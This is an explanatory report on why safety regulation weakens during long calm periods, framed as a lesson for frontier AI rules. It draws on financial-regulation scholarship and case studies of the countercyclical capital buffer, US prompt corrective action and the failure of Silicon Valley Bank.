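# Designing AI safety rules that survive long quiet periods

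## Why safety rules weaken when nothing goes wrong

Safety regulation limits how firms may run activities that can do great damage when they fail, such as banking, chemical manufacture, offshore drilling and nuclear power. Legislators write much of it soon after a disaster. Parts of it then weaken during a quiet period, a stretch of years without a visible disaster in that field. A legislature may repeal a rule or let it lapse, an agency may put off enforcing it, or a budget may shrink. In this report, erosion means this weakening, and the regulatory cycle means the pattern of rules tightening after a crisis and loosening in the calm that follows. Legislators now face the same prospect with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), which drew attention after a series of incidents in 2026.

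Safety rules weaken partly because their costs are easier to see than their benefits. The costs appear every year in the accounts of the firms that comply, while a disaster that a rule prevented leaves no record. A quiet period could mean that the rule works, that the hazard was always smaller than people feared, or that the field has been lucky, and years of calm do little to show which explanation is right. Suppose that a rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. The probability of twenty years without a disaster is then about 82% with the rule (0.99^20) and about 67% without it (0.98^20). Someone who saw only the twenty calm years could hardly tell whether the rule had done anything, and the firms that pay for it have a motive to say that it had not.

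### The regulatory cycle

Scholars of financial law have described the cycle in most detail. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) starts from the economist Hyman Minsky's account of booms and busts, in which investors forget the last crash after a calm spell and borrow more. Prices rise, and debt makes the system so fragile that a little bad news sets off widespread selling. If that is right, limits on borrowing should be countercyclical, tightening in the boom and relaxing after the crash, when credit is already scarce. Governments mostly do the reverse. Stuart Banner, a legal historian whom McDonnell cites, found that most of the major new rules in three centuries of English and American securities law came right after crashes, though he calls this a general trend with exceptions.

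McDonnell gives two causes. One is availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent and vivid events. As a crash recedes, voters and journalists stop thinking about it. During a boom, even a well-informed regulator will underestimate the chance of another crash and therefore undervalue the rules against it. In a market, a trader who spots other people's mistake can sometimes profit by betting against it, which helps correct it, but politics has fewer such corrections.

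The other cause is the balance of interests. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with much at stake organise easily, while large groups whose members each have little at stake do not, because every member can leave the work to the others. Banks are a small group of this kind, and their customers are a large one. Politicians who want re-election gain votes and campaign money from the side that follows the issue. Regulators rely on slanted technical information from the industry, and some of them come from the industry or hope to work there later.

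A crash upsets this balance for a while. The public feels the loss and learns of frauds that the boom had hidden. Politicians who seem to favour Wall Street risk losing votes, and regulators are ashamed of having missed the danger. Some bankers also want new rules, because crashes ruin many of them too. Then attention moves elsewhere and the organised side recovers its advantage.

It is unclear how far this applies beyond finance. McDonnell notes that scholars have found crisis-driven rules in many fields, but he thinks the cycle is more pronounced in finance because the same bias that loosens the rules also inflates the market they govern. The account of interest groups probably applies better to a chemical plant or an oil rig than the account of booms does.

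Even within finance, the link between crises and legislation is disputed. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) covers seven major US statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds no pattern of responding to crises. A close election, a bank megamerger and a pandemic also set off major legislation. The paper argues that financial laws are passed by temporary coalitions, some of which break up while Congress is still debating the bill. This is a separate reason to expect laws to weaken, since a law's original supporters may not defend it ten years later, whether or not a crisis produced it.

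### Three views of what goes wrong

McDonnell sorts the scholarship into three models. All three include the cycle but differ on which half of it causes the harm. He warns that the models are simplifications and may not exactly match any one scholar's view.

In Model 1, governments overreact to both crashes and booms. After a crash, they write hasty rules aimed at the last crisis, which burden lenders when they are weakest. During a boom, they loosen rules they should tighten. Over decades these errors roughly cancel, so the average level of regulation is about right even though the timing is wrong.

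In Model 2, the main fault lies in the laws that legislators make during a crisis. Its leading proponent, Roberta Romano of Yale Law School, speaks of an "iron law" of financial regulation. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, and so adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. In her account, flaws are inevitable because financial markets are uncertain and keep changing, and the checks and balances of American government make the laws hard to revise or repeal, so regulation accumulates with each crisis. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, still described new statutes piling up on old ones in an increasingly opaque regime.

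Proponents of Model 2 also think the contest over rules in quiet periods is fairer than Olson's theory suggests, because some organized interests favor regulation. Established firms may like rules that keep newcomers out, and plaintiffs' lawyers like rules that encourage lawsuits. Retailers wanted the caps on payment-card fees that Congress put into the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. Regulators gain influence when their responsibilities grow. Proponents conclude that what looks like erosion is mostly overdue repair, and that there may be too little of it.

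In Model 3, the main fault lies in the boom. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes investors as a scattered group that wins only when a crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to bear the cost of organising it. In what he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve", lawmakers then pass a reform, agencies implement it with growing hesitation, enforcement turns tepid, and finally the legislature cuts the law back. Efforts to prevent systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure brings down others, fare worst. Coffee calls this prevention a "political orphan", as even pension funds and unions, which normally speak for investors, may side with the banks because tighter lending can eliminate jobs.

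The two camps can interpret the same facts in opposite ways. Romano reported that four years after Dodd-Frank, regulators had missed 45% of the law's 280 rulemaking deadlines. They had finished 52% of its 398 required rules and had not yet proposed 24%. In Coffee's theory, such delay is the beginning of erosion. Romano grants that heavy lobbying slowed the work, but she infers from a long delay that Congress probably drafted the task badly, because regulators have a strong incentive to act promptly to avoid a reprimand from Congress. Her inference holds only if Congress keeps watching the regulators, and Coffee argues that it stops.

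*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) contrasts the US financial laws of the 1930s, which stood largely untouched for about half a century, with Dodd-Frank, which had a few years at most. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, who were also more closely tied to the reforms that followed. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, nobody could have campaigned to repeal mutual fund regulation, but people don't have strong feelings about a large bank's exact leverage ratio. He also observes that the European Union was slower than the United States to write its post-2008 rules and has been much slower to undo them, possibly because no single party or election controls Brussels.

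McDonnell thinks Model 1 fits American history best. Deregulation began in earnest around 1970, which counts against those proponents of Model 2 who see almost no loosening in good times. But on the eve of Dodd-Frank, the United States still had far more extensive financial rules than before the 1930s, which counts against the more pessimistic versions of Model 3. He also sees signs of useful pruning, since deposit insurance survived while most limits on interest rates were removed. He calls the result "at most third best". He admits that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter and that the JOBS Act of 2012 is a counterexample, because it loosened securities rules only a few years after the crash. His conclusion that the long-run level of regulation is about right also depends on a prior judgement of what the right level is.

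Which design seems wise depends on the model one chooses. People who fear bad laws passed in a crisis will want new rules to be hard to adopt and old ones easy to remove, which is why Romano would give crisis laws an expiry date. People who fear that rules will be weakened during a boom will want them to be hard to remove. Under Model 1, every hurdle can block good changes as well as bad ones, and McDonnell gives judicial review as an example. A court that examines an agency's reasons closely may stop careless deregulation, but in 2011 a federal appeals court used that power to strike down a rule McDonnell thought worthy, on shareholders' nominations of directors.

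A rule's survival is not a merit in itself. For decades after 1933, a rule called Regulation Q capped the interest that US banks could pay on deposits, and McDonnell finds it very hard to justify. A design that protected all rules equally well would have protected that one. Coffee similarly concedes that Dodd-Frank probably set its threshold for the strictest bank supervision too low, at $50 billion in assets. Congress later raised it to $250 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

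### The forms of erosion

Erosion takes seven forms, and several of them leave the text of the law intact.

- Repeal: the legislature abolishes the rule, as Congress did in 1999 with the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking.
- Expiry: a law with an end date lapses because nobody renews it.
- Delay: the agency postpones the rule or never finishes it. US regulators drafted Dodd-Frank's limits on incentive pay in finance but, by 2018, had adopted none of them.
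- A raised threshold: the duties stay the same and fewer firms owe them, as with the move from $50 billion to $250 billion.
- Disuse: the agency stops enforcing the rule or reads it so leniently that it no longer binds. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had loosened much of Glass-Steagall this way long before the repeal.
- Reorganisation: the government dissolves, merges or restructures the agency in charge.
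- Budget cuts: the rule stands, but the agency can no longer afford to apply it.

McDonnell thinks a rule is most likely to loosen without anyone acting against it. An industry invents products that the old rule does not clearly cover, and the regulator leaves them alone. The market for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, grew this way. When the US derivatives regulator proposed in the 1990s to bring such products under its rules, the securities industry opposed the proposal.

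### Five design features

Lawmakers can try to protect a rule against gradual weakening when they write it, while the public is still paying attention. Between them, regulators of banks, chemical plants, offshore drilling, nuclear power and air quality have tried five features that might help.

The simplest design choice is whether a law is permanent or expires. A permanent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so its opponents must assemble a majority to end it. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, possibly in the middle of a quiet period.

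An automatic trigger requires a set action once a measured quantity crosses a stated threshold. This takes the decision away from officials when they are under the most pressure. Guided discretion is a weaker version in which a formula produces a recommended action and officials decide whether to take it.

Countercyclical buffers are reserves that regulators make firms build up in good times to draw on in bad ones. Dodd-Frank and the international Basel III standards both call for countercyclical bank capital requirements. McDonnell doubts that officials with discretion would raise the requirements in a boom, because they are subject to the same optimism and lobbying as everyone else, and he would prefer a more or less automatic rule. But it is hard to find a measure for such a rule that tracks the danger and that banks cannot easily game. Bubbles are hard to spot, and he points out that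 they generally would not occur otherwise.

Periodic review is a legal duty to re-examine a rule at fixed intervals. Unlike a sunset clause, it leaves the rule in force if nobody acts. McDonnell suggests that independent experts, rather than the agency that runs the law, should carry out such a review after about five years. A law can also require a study before any new rule is made, as Dodd-Frank did dozens of times. The study must last long enough for people to learn something but end before the will to regulate has gone.

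The last feature is separating safety regulation from promotion of the industry. Some agencies must do both, and lawmakers can split the two jobs between different bodies. McDonnell's survey of remedies does not cover this split, but his discussion of agencies' independence from politicians includes a relevant example. He reports that many people credit the Federal Reserve's independence for its relative success in monetary policy. The Fed did worse as a bank regulator, in part, he thinks, because it seems to have regarded regulation as less central to its identity.

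## The countercyclical capital buffer for banks

The countercyclical capital buffer is a rule designed to counter the regulatory cycle. Authorities raise the buffer while credit is booming and remove it when the boom ends. McDonnell doubted that officials with discretion would raise it. European regulators have had this power since 2014, so his prediction can now be checked against what they did.

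Banks fund most of their lending with money they owe to depositors and other creditors. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders and retained profits. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails to repay its creditors. Regulators set the required amount of capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates these by multiplying each asset by a weight that reflects its riskiness and adding up the results. Under the standard weights, a €100 million loan to a company without a credit rating counts in full, while a bond of the same size from a highly rated government counts as zero.

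Capital requirements can make a recession worse. Losses reduce a bank's capital and push its capital ratio towards the minimum, and the bank can restore the ratio by lending less. If many banks do this at once, sound firms lose access to credit and the losses grow. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, tried to deal with this by including the countercyclical capital buffer in Basel III, its response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. According to its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the aim is for the banking system as a whole to keep lending through a crisis, which is more demanding than keeping each bank solvent. The buffer might also slow a boom by making credit more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit. Babić and Fahr (2019), in *Shelter from the storm*,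 compare the buffer to a levee, which serves people who live by the ocean better than trying to calm the waves.

### From credit to a buffer rate

The Committee gave every country the same formula as a starting point. The national authority first divides the total debt of households and non-financial companies by GDP. It counts debt from every kind of lender, at home or abroad, because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed. A narrower measure would also miss lending that moved outside the banks to escape the rule.

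The authority then compares this ratio with its long-run trend, which it calculates with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter fits a smooth line to the data, and a higher value of its parameter, lambda, makes the line smoother. Economists usually set lambda to 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last much longer, so its trend moves slowly. The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, which is all an official deciding at the time would have.

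The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. The formula turns it into a buffer rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- if the gap is 2 points or less, the buffer is zero;
- if the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8;
- if the gap is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 points, halfway between the thresholds, gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need €2.5 billion of capital on top of its other requirements.

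The Committee published the British figures as an illustration. The last column applies the formula to them.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Buffer from the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 Q1 | 114.3 | 116.0 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.91 |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41 |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
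| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The gap passed 2 points three years before the third quarter of 2007, the Committee's start date for the British crisis. This is roughly what the Committee intended. It had chosen the thresholds by looking back at past crises, so that the gap would cross the lower one two to three years before a crisis and the buffer would reach its maximum before the most severe crises. The formula's good fit to those crises is therefore weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

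An authority announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can build the capital gradually, for example by keeping more of their profits. A cut takes effect at once, because banks that are already taking losses would otherwise reduce their lending to meet the old requirement. The notice period can make an increase come too late. If an authority had set the rate at 2.5% in the autumn of 2006, following the formula, and given a full year's notice, the whole buffer would have been in place only as the crisis began. An authority can also cancel an increase before it takes effect. Germany decided on a rate of 0.25% in 2019 and withdrew it in March 2020, so German banks never had to hold it.

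Another provision deals with competition from foreign banks. A bank's own rate is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. When one country sets a rate, supervisors in other countries must apply it, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans in that country. They may require more but not less. Without this rule, any authority that raised its buffer in a boom would face the complaint that foreign banks would take business from its own banks.

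### Why the formula is only a guide

In a drafting passage quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, the Committee ruled out a strict rule that would bind authorities to the formula, because nobody could be confident that an indicator would never give a false signal. Under the final guidance, authorities must calculate and publish the formula's result, but it need not dominate their decision. They can set a higher or lower rate if they explain why in public. This guided discretion differs from the mandatory triggers that US law applies to individual weak banks.

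The Committee had good reason to choose the gap, because each of the other indicators it compared had a clear fault. House and share prices rose before crises but fell back towards their trends well before the crises began, so a buffer tied to them would have been released too early. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, gave a good signal before 2007 but a poorer one over the longer American record. Bank losses are low throughout a good period, and, as in the example of the twenty calm years, the absence of harm is a poor measure of the danger. A rule tied to losses would demand a very large buffer early in every expansion and could not distinguish a mild upswing from a dangerous one.

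But the gap has faults of its own, and critics have found several:

- **Crises from abroad.** In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged about −11 points, and Switzerland's was 1.2, so the formula gave German banks no domestic buffer at all. Their trouble came from foreign exposures. The weighted average across countries would have helped a little, since some of their borrowers were in countries with a positive rate.
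- **The denominator.** The ratio rises if GDP falls, so the formula can recommend a higher buffer in a recession. The economists Repullo and Saurina made this objection in 2011. The British gap was at its widest in early 2009, when the economy was shrinking.
- **The filter.** The econometrician James Hamilton argued in 2018 that the Hodrick-Prescott filter creates patterns that are not in the data and behaves inconsistently at the end of a series, which is the part an official needs. He also thought that users often set lambda too high.
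- **A drifting baseline.** A long boom pulls the trend up with it. In the third quarter of 2007 a British ratio of 150% was 14 points above trend. By the second quarter of 2009 the trend itself had reached 150%, so the same level of debt would have counted as normal.

The last fault matters most for a rule that has to survive a quiet period. In the regulatory cycle, people gradually come to see a risky situation as normal, and a trend computed from recent experience can build the same error into the formula. A slower-moving trend would reduce the problem, but the formula would then take longer to stop treating lasting changes in a country's financial system as a boom.

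Defenders have answers to some of this. The Committee tells officials not to follow the formula when the ratio has risen only because GDP fell, and to treat the trend as a starting point for their own estimate of sustainable credit. Drehmann and Yetman tested Hamilton's preferred alternative in 2018 and found that it did no better. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, grants that many criticisms have merit but argues that others rest on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose. It finds the gap to be a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises. Much of the defence comes from the institution that proposed the gap, and Drehmann was a co-author of the 2010 study behind the Committee's choice. The defenders also claim only that no other single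 indicator gives better warning of a crisis.

None of this helps much with deciding when to release the buffer. After the 2007 crisis began, credit kept growing for a time in Britain and Spain, and GDP grew for more than a year in several countries. The Committee concluded that officials would have to watch market prices and bank losses and use their judgement.

### What officials did with their discretion

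At the end of 2019 the buffer averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets across the EU, out of 4% for all capital buffers combined. Most member states had set a small rate or none. This may be the inaction McDonnell predicted, but it may also be because the formula itself gave zero in many countries. Borrowing had fallen after the crisis while trends were still high, so the credit gap in those countries was below zero between 2015 and 2019.

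Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, a working paper of the Austrian central bank, tested whether authorities followed the formula. They took every buffer rate announced in the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023 for which they had data, and compared it with the rate the formula had given two or four quarters earlier. If authorities had followed the formula, the estimated coefficient would have been close to 1. It was −0.03 at two quarters and roughly zero at four, and neither was statistically different from zero. The gap and the level of credit explained the announced rates no better when Döme and Sigmund entered them directly.

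In 2014 the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, recommended using other indicators alongside the credit-to-GDP gap, including house prices, loan growth and the current account. Döme and Sigmund found that these did not drive buffer decisions either. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, also found that the gap was not crucial, and called this a puzzle.

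In Döme and Sigmund's data, the average announced rate was 0.30% and the average rate from the formula was 0.16%. Authorities as a group set higher rates than the formula suggested, though not in the same places or at the same times, so these results do not show that officials were lax. The study is better evidence that guided discretion became plain discretion than that the discretion always favoured the banks.

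One finding does suggest that banks may affect the buffer, which was about 0.4 percentage points higher on average where they paid none of the cost of their own supervision. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may have undue influence over an agency they fund, or that such an agency may lack the resources to do its job. The result is fragile because it rests on 28 countries and is significant only at the 10% level. The strongest effect also comes from full government funding, which only Sweden has, and Sweden sets high buffers generally.

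The paper also estimates that, if the formula had been binding before 2007, EU banks would have needed about €287 billion of additional capital by the end of 2006. EU governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. The paper describes the €287 billion as an upper bound, because it assumes that banks had no spare capital to count towards the buffer and that the requirement would not have slowed lending. The EU total also doesn't show where the capital would have been. Spanish or Irish capital could not have covered losses in Germany, where the formula gave zero. The maximum rate would have been too low in Britain, where the Bank of England has estimated that banks needed a buffer of between 3.5% and 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit.

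The Federal Reserve has been able to apply the buffer to the largest US banks since 2013, but by 2025 it had never set a rate above zero. For most of that period the credit gap was negative in the United States too. In March 2019, after a long expansion, the Fed's governors voted four to one to leave the rate at zero. The dissenter, Lael Brainard, wanted banks to build up capital while their profits were high. When the pandemic arrived a year later, the Fed had no countercyclical buffer to release.

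### The release of March 2020

The Bank of England did have a buffer to release. On 11 March 2020 it cut the UK rate from 1% to zero with immediate effect and cancelled a rise to 2% that it had announced for the end of that year. After the 2016 vote to leave the EU, it had similarly withdrawn an increase that had not yet taken effect. Neither event had anything to do with excessive credit, and the Bank could not have foreseen the pandemic and built up capital for it. It had a buffer to release in 2020 because it had decided in 2016 to hold one in ordinary times.

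Other European authorities with a positive rate also cut it that month, but most had little to cut. In the euro area's banking union, the countries whose banks are supervised under a common system led by the European Central Bank (ECB), authorities freed more than €140 billion of capital. Behn, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer*, attribute only €6 billion of this to domestic releases of the countercyclical buffer. An ECB count from May 2020, which does not separate out domestic releases, gives €12 billion. Both figures are less than a tenth of the total. Supervisors provided most of the relief through improvised changes to other requirements, and Behn and colleagues doubt that these would be available in another crisis.

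An announced release also seems to work better than a buffer that banks are merely allowed to use. A bank can use its ordinary buffers to absorb losses without permission, but it then faces automatic limits on its dividends and may worry about how investors will react. During the pandemic, banks with little capital above their buffers increased their lending less than others did. Behn and colleagues cite research in which regulators' capital relief supported lending, most strongly at the banks with the least capital to spare.

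It was not a full test, though, because governments guaranteed loans and supported incomes on such a scale that the expected losses never occurred. Nobody has yet seen banks draw on a released countercyclical buffer to absorb heavy losses.

### A buffer above zero in ordinary times

Under a "positive neutral" rate, the buffer is above zero even when officials think risks are neither high nor low. They raise it further in a boom and cut it in a crisis. The Bank of England introduced the first such rate in 2016, at 1%, and doubled it to 2% in 2019. Many other authorities copied this approach after the pandemic.

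Under the original design, the buffer starts at zero, and somebody has to argue for an increase while times are good. With a positive neutral rate, banks hold the capital by default, and somebody has to argue for releasing it. This directly addresses McDonnell's doubt, but it is rarely the stated reason for adopting the rate. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), an ECB/ESRB survey of the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, found that only two named inaction bias as a motive, though 17 counted the rate's effect on inaction and on uncertainty about risk among its benefits.

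The most common motives were practical. Seventeen countries said they could not identify growing risks with confidence, partly because the data arrive late, and seventeen wanted to be sure of acting in time. Fifteen wanted to build the buffer gradually, which costs banks less. Fifteen wanted protection against shocks unrelated to credit, such as pandemics, wars and natural disasters. Behn and colleagues offer some evidence for this last concern. They studied 232 banks in 14 countries around past banking crises and found that a sizeable share made heavy losses even where indicators had been below the usual warning level before the crisis.

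Some countries still object to switching on the buffer when credit is not excessive. Seven thought other tools suited such shocks better, chiefly the systemic risk buffer, a separate EU requirement that can cover almost any danger to the financial system that other buffers miss. Italy has used that tool instead. Seven were unsure whether the law allows it, since EU law ties the countercyclical buffer to credit growth. Spain got round the problem by describing ordinary conditions as a "standard" level of cyclical risk, so there is always some risk to justify the rate, and Hong Kong changed its law in 2023.

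The other objection is cost, since requiring more capital can make loans more expensive and slow economic growth. Authorities mentioned both effects, along with the difficulty of explaining a more complicated rule. Several thought they could reduce the cost to the economy by raising the buffer while banks are profitable and risks are not yet high. Some also feared that banks would not use released capital if they expected to have to rebuild it soon. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) leaves the choice to each country and takes no position on whether the approach is better than the alternatives.

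A country can adopt a positive neutral rate without requiring banks to hold more capital. The Dutch central bank had required its three largest banks to hold a systemic risk buffer of 3%. It cut that requirement in the pandemic and later replaced it with a countercyclical buffer of 2% for all banks, a change the ECB/ESRB report calls capital-neutral. Much of the benefit was that the central bank could now release the capital in a crisis. Most countries in the survey saw no need to offset the new rate by lowering other requirements.

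The rate seems fairly well protected against gradual weakening. Only three countries planned to reassess its level on a set timetable, every two or three years, and most did not expect to change it regularly. Norway's central bank also says that it should not cut the buffer automatically when risks seem to recede. The weak point is the period after a release, because most countries plan on about a year without increases and only two fix the length of that pause. In the other countries, officials start rebuilding the buffer when they judge that conditions are good enough, and they could delay for the same reasons that McDonnell expected them to delay the first increase. Most have not delayed so far. By the end of 2022, 12 of the 21 banking union countries had a positive rate, up from eight before the pandemic, and some had raised it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the economic outlook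 was getting worse. Britain's buffer was back at 2% by July 2023.

Counts of adopters differ in coverage and criteria. The Basel Committee listed 17 jurisdictions in November 2024, including Britain, Australia and Hong Kong, as well as South Africa, which had only proposed the change. The ECB and ESRB also listed 17 two months later, but their list covers only the European Economic Area and includes Denmark and Norway, which build the buffer early without naming a target. Together the lists contain 21 jurisdictions. The rates range from 0.5% to 2%, and 1% is the most common.

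Döme and Sigmund found that countries with this policy set rates about one percentage point higher than the others. This difference alone accounted for some 44% of the variation in their data, compared with about 5% for the credit gap and the level of credit. Part of that is true by definition, since a country that promises a positive rate will usually have one. But these countries kept their promise during a period when the formula mostly gave zero.

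Several of the newer rates were due to take effect in 2026. According to the two reports, Portugal's 0.75% and South Africa's 1% were to start in January, Poland was to move from 1% to 2% in late September, and Greece was to reach its 0.5% target and Spain its 1% target on 1 October. Most of the authorities in the European survey wanted the EU to amend its law to give the credit gap less weight in setting the buffer, and they had already begun to give it less weight in practice.

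## Automatic intervention in weak banks

The countercyclical buffer leaves officials free to decide when to act. They have much less freedom when an individual US bank is running out of capital, because Congress created a system called prompt corrective action in 1991. Regulators sort banks into categories by their capital ratios and must intervene more severely as a bank's capital falls.

Congress was reacting to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which supervisors had been slow to close failed savings banks. Delay is costly because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers of failed banks, generally up to $250,000 each, from a fund that banks pay into. The owners of an insolvent bank have nothing left to lose, so while it stays open they may gamble on risky loans, and insured depositors have no reason to leave. Supervisors are tempted to wait anyway, because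 closing a bank is unpopular and it might recover.

### The capital categories

Regulators use three main ratios. The total capital ratio is a bank's capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The Tier 1 ratio leaves out lower-quality capital, such as long-term debt that ranks behind deposits, and counts mainly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total assets, with no risk weights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set out the categories as they stood after the financial crisis in *Bank Regulation* (2011):

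| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | None |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators take stronger measures, such as removing managers |
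| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank must meet the thresholds for all three ratios to count as well or adequately capitalised, and one low ratio is enough to put it in a lower category. In 2013 regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added another ratio, which counts only common equity as capital.

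Other parts of the 1991 law leave the choice to officials. If a bank behaves unsafely, they can treat it as if it were in a lower category, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. They can also demand a corrective plan from a bank that breaches standards on management, pay or asset quality, but GAO had found that they made limited use of this power.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets and $800 million of risk-weighted assets. It funds itself with $72 million of Tier 1 capital, $10 million of long-term debt that counts towards total capital, and $918 million of deposits. Its property loans then go bad. Each loss it records reduces its capital and its assets by the same amount.

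| Losses so far ($ million) | Total capital ratio (%) | Tier 1 ratio (%) | Leverage ratio (%) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | Well capitalised |
| 12 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | Adequately capitalised |
| 22 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 | Undercapitalised |
| 40 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 54 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | Critically undercapitalised |

After $22 million of losses, the bank needs only a little over $2 million of new capital to leave the undercapitalised category, but investors may refuse to provide it if they expect more losses. After $54 million of losses, regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank. On its books, the bank still has $946 million of assets against $918 million of deposits, so closing it should cost the insurance fund nothing. But if those assets sell for 90 cents on the dollar, they raise only $851 million, and the fund may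 have to cover the remaining $67 million of deposits. The 2% capital threshold protects the fund only if the bank's accounts are close to accurate. The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had about $93 billion of assets and cost the fund an estimated $24 billion, or roughly 26% of those assets.

### The test after 2007

The system was rarely needed in its first 16 years. Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then 25 banks failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. Another 92 failed in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions*.

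GAO found that 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks when the period ended. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. The remaining 30 were open and out of trouble.

All 270 failures caused a loss to the fund, whose balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to about −$21 billion at the end of 2009. Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a line. Losses as a share of assets were about the same whether or not a bank had been through the process. That is a poor result for a law meant to limit losses, but the comparison is rough because the 25 were generally larger and regulators said that some banks had failed because they suddenly lost funding.

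The main problem was that the rules relied on capital, which is a lagging indicator. Capital falls only once a bank accepts that a loan is bad and records a loss, usually some time after the borrower has begun missing payments. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalised categories. GAO concluded that by then a bank might be beyond saving whatever regulators did.

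GAO tested whether other measures would have given earlier warning. It combined financial ratios that researchers in the 1990s had linked to past failures with a measure of how heavily a bank lent to one sector, and used them to predict failures one to two years ahead. Asset quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand) were important predictors. They also did better at identifying the banks that had failed without crossing a capital line.

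Officials could have acted on such signs without a trigger, but often did not. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank crossed a capital threshold or failed. Automatic triggers were meant to prevent such delays, which persisted wherever no trigger applied.

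The case for the system rests largely on statements from the agencies that run it. They told GAO that it makes closures more orderly and encourages banks to raise capital. GAO's count could easily miss the second benefit, because a bank that sold new shares to stay above the line would not appear among the 569. The agencies also said that Congress had not designed the system for so steep a downturn. The system failed at its main goal in a severe crisis, but it may still have been better than none. Nobody can observe what the losses would have been if supervisors had been free to wait, as they were in the 1980s.

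Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted changes. The most popular was to build a bank's risk profile into the categories, followed by higher ratios and an additional trigger such as poor asset quality. GAO asked regulators to consider triggers that did not depend on capital, and they generally agreed. Regulators considered the idea but had not adopted it by the time of the next large failures, according to a GAO review covered by ABA Banking Journal (2023).

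### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology and life-science companies, failed on 10 March 2023 with its capital ratios well above every threshold for automatic intervention. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money from a boom in venture capital. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and the bank had put the money mainly into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw.

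The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), published a review of the bank's failure within seven weeks, written by staff who had not supervised SVB directly. They found that SVB had exceeded its capital requirements, including the extra buffer, at the end of every year from 2017 to 2022. At the end of 2022 it reported common equity equal to 12.1% of risk-weighted assets.

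That figure left out a loss the bank already knew about. The rules let a bank of SVB's size ignore changes in the market value of "available-for-sale" securities, which it might sell before they mature. Counting those changes would have cut SVB's capital by $1.9 billion and the ratio to 10.4%, still far too high to set off a trigger. Securities that a bank intends to hold until they mature stay at their original cost under either method.

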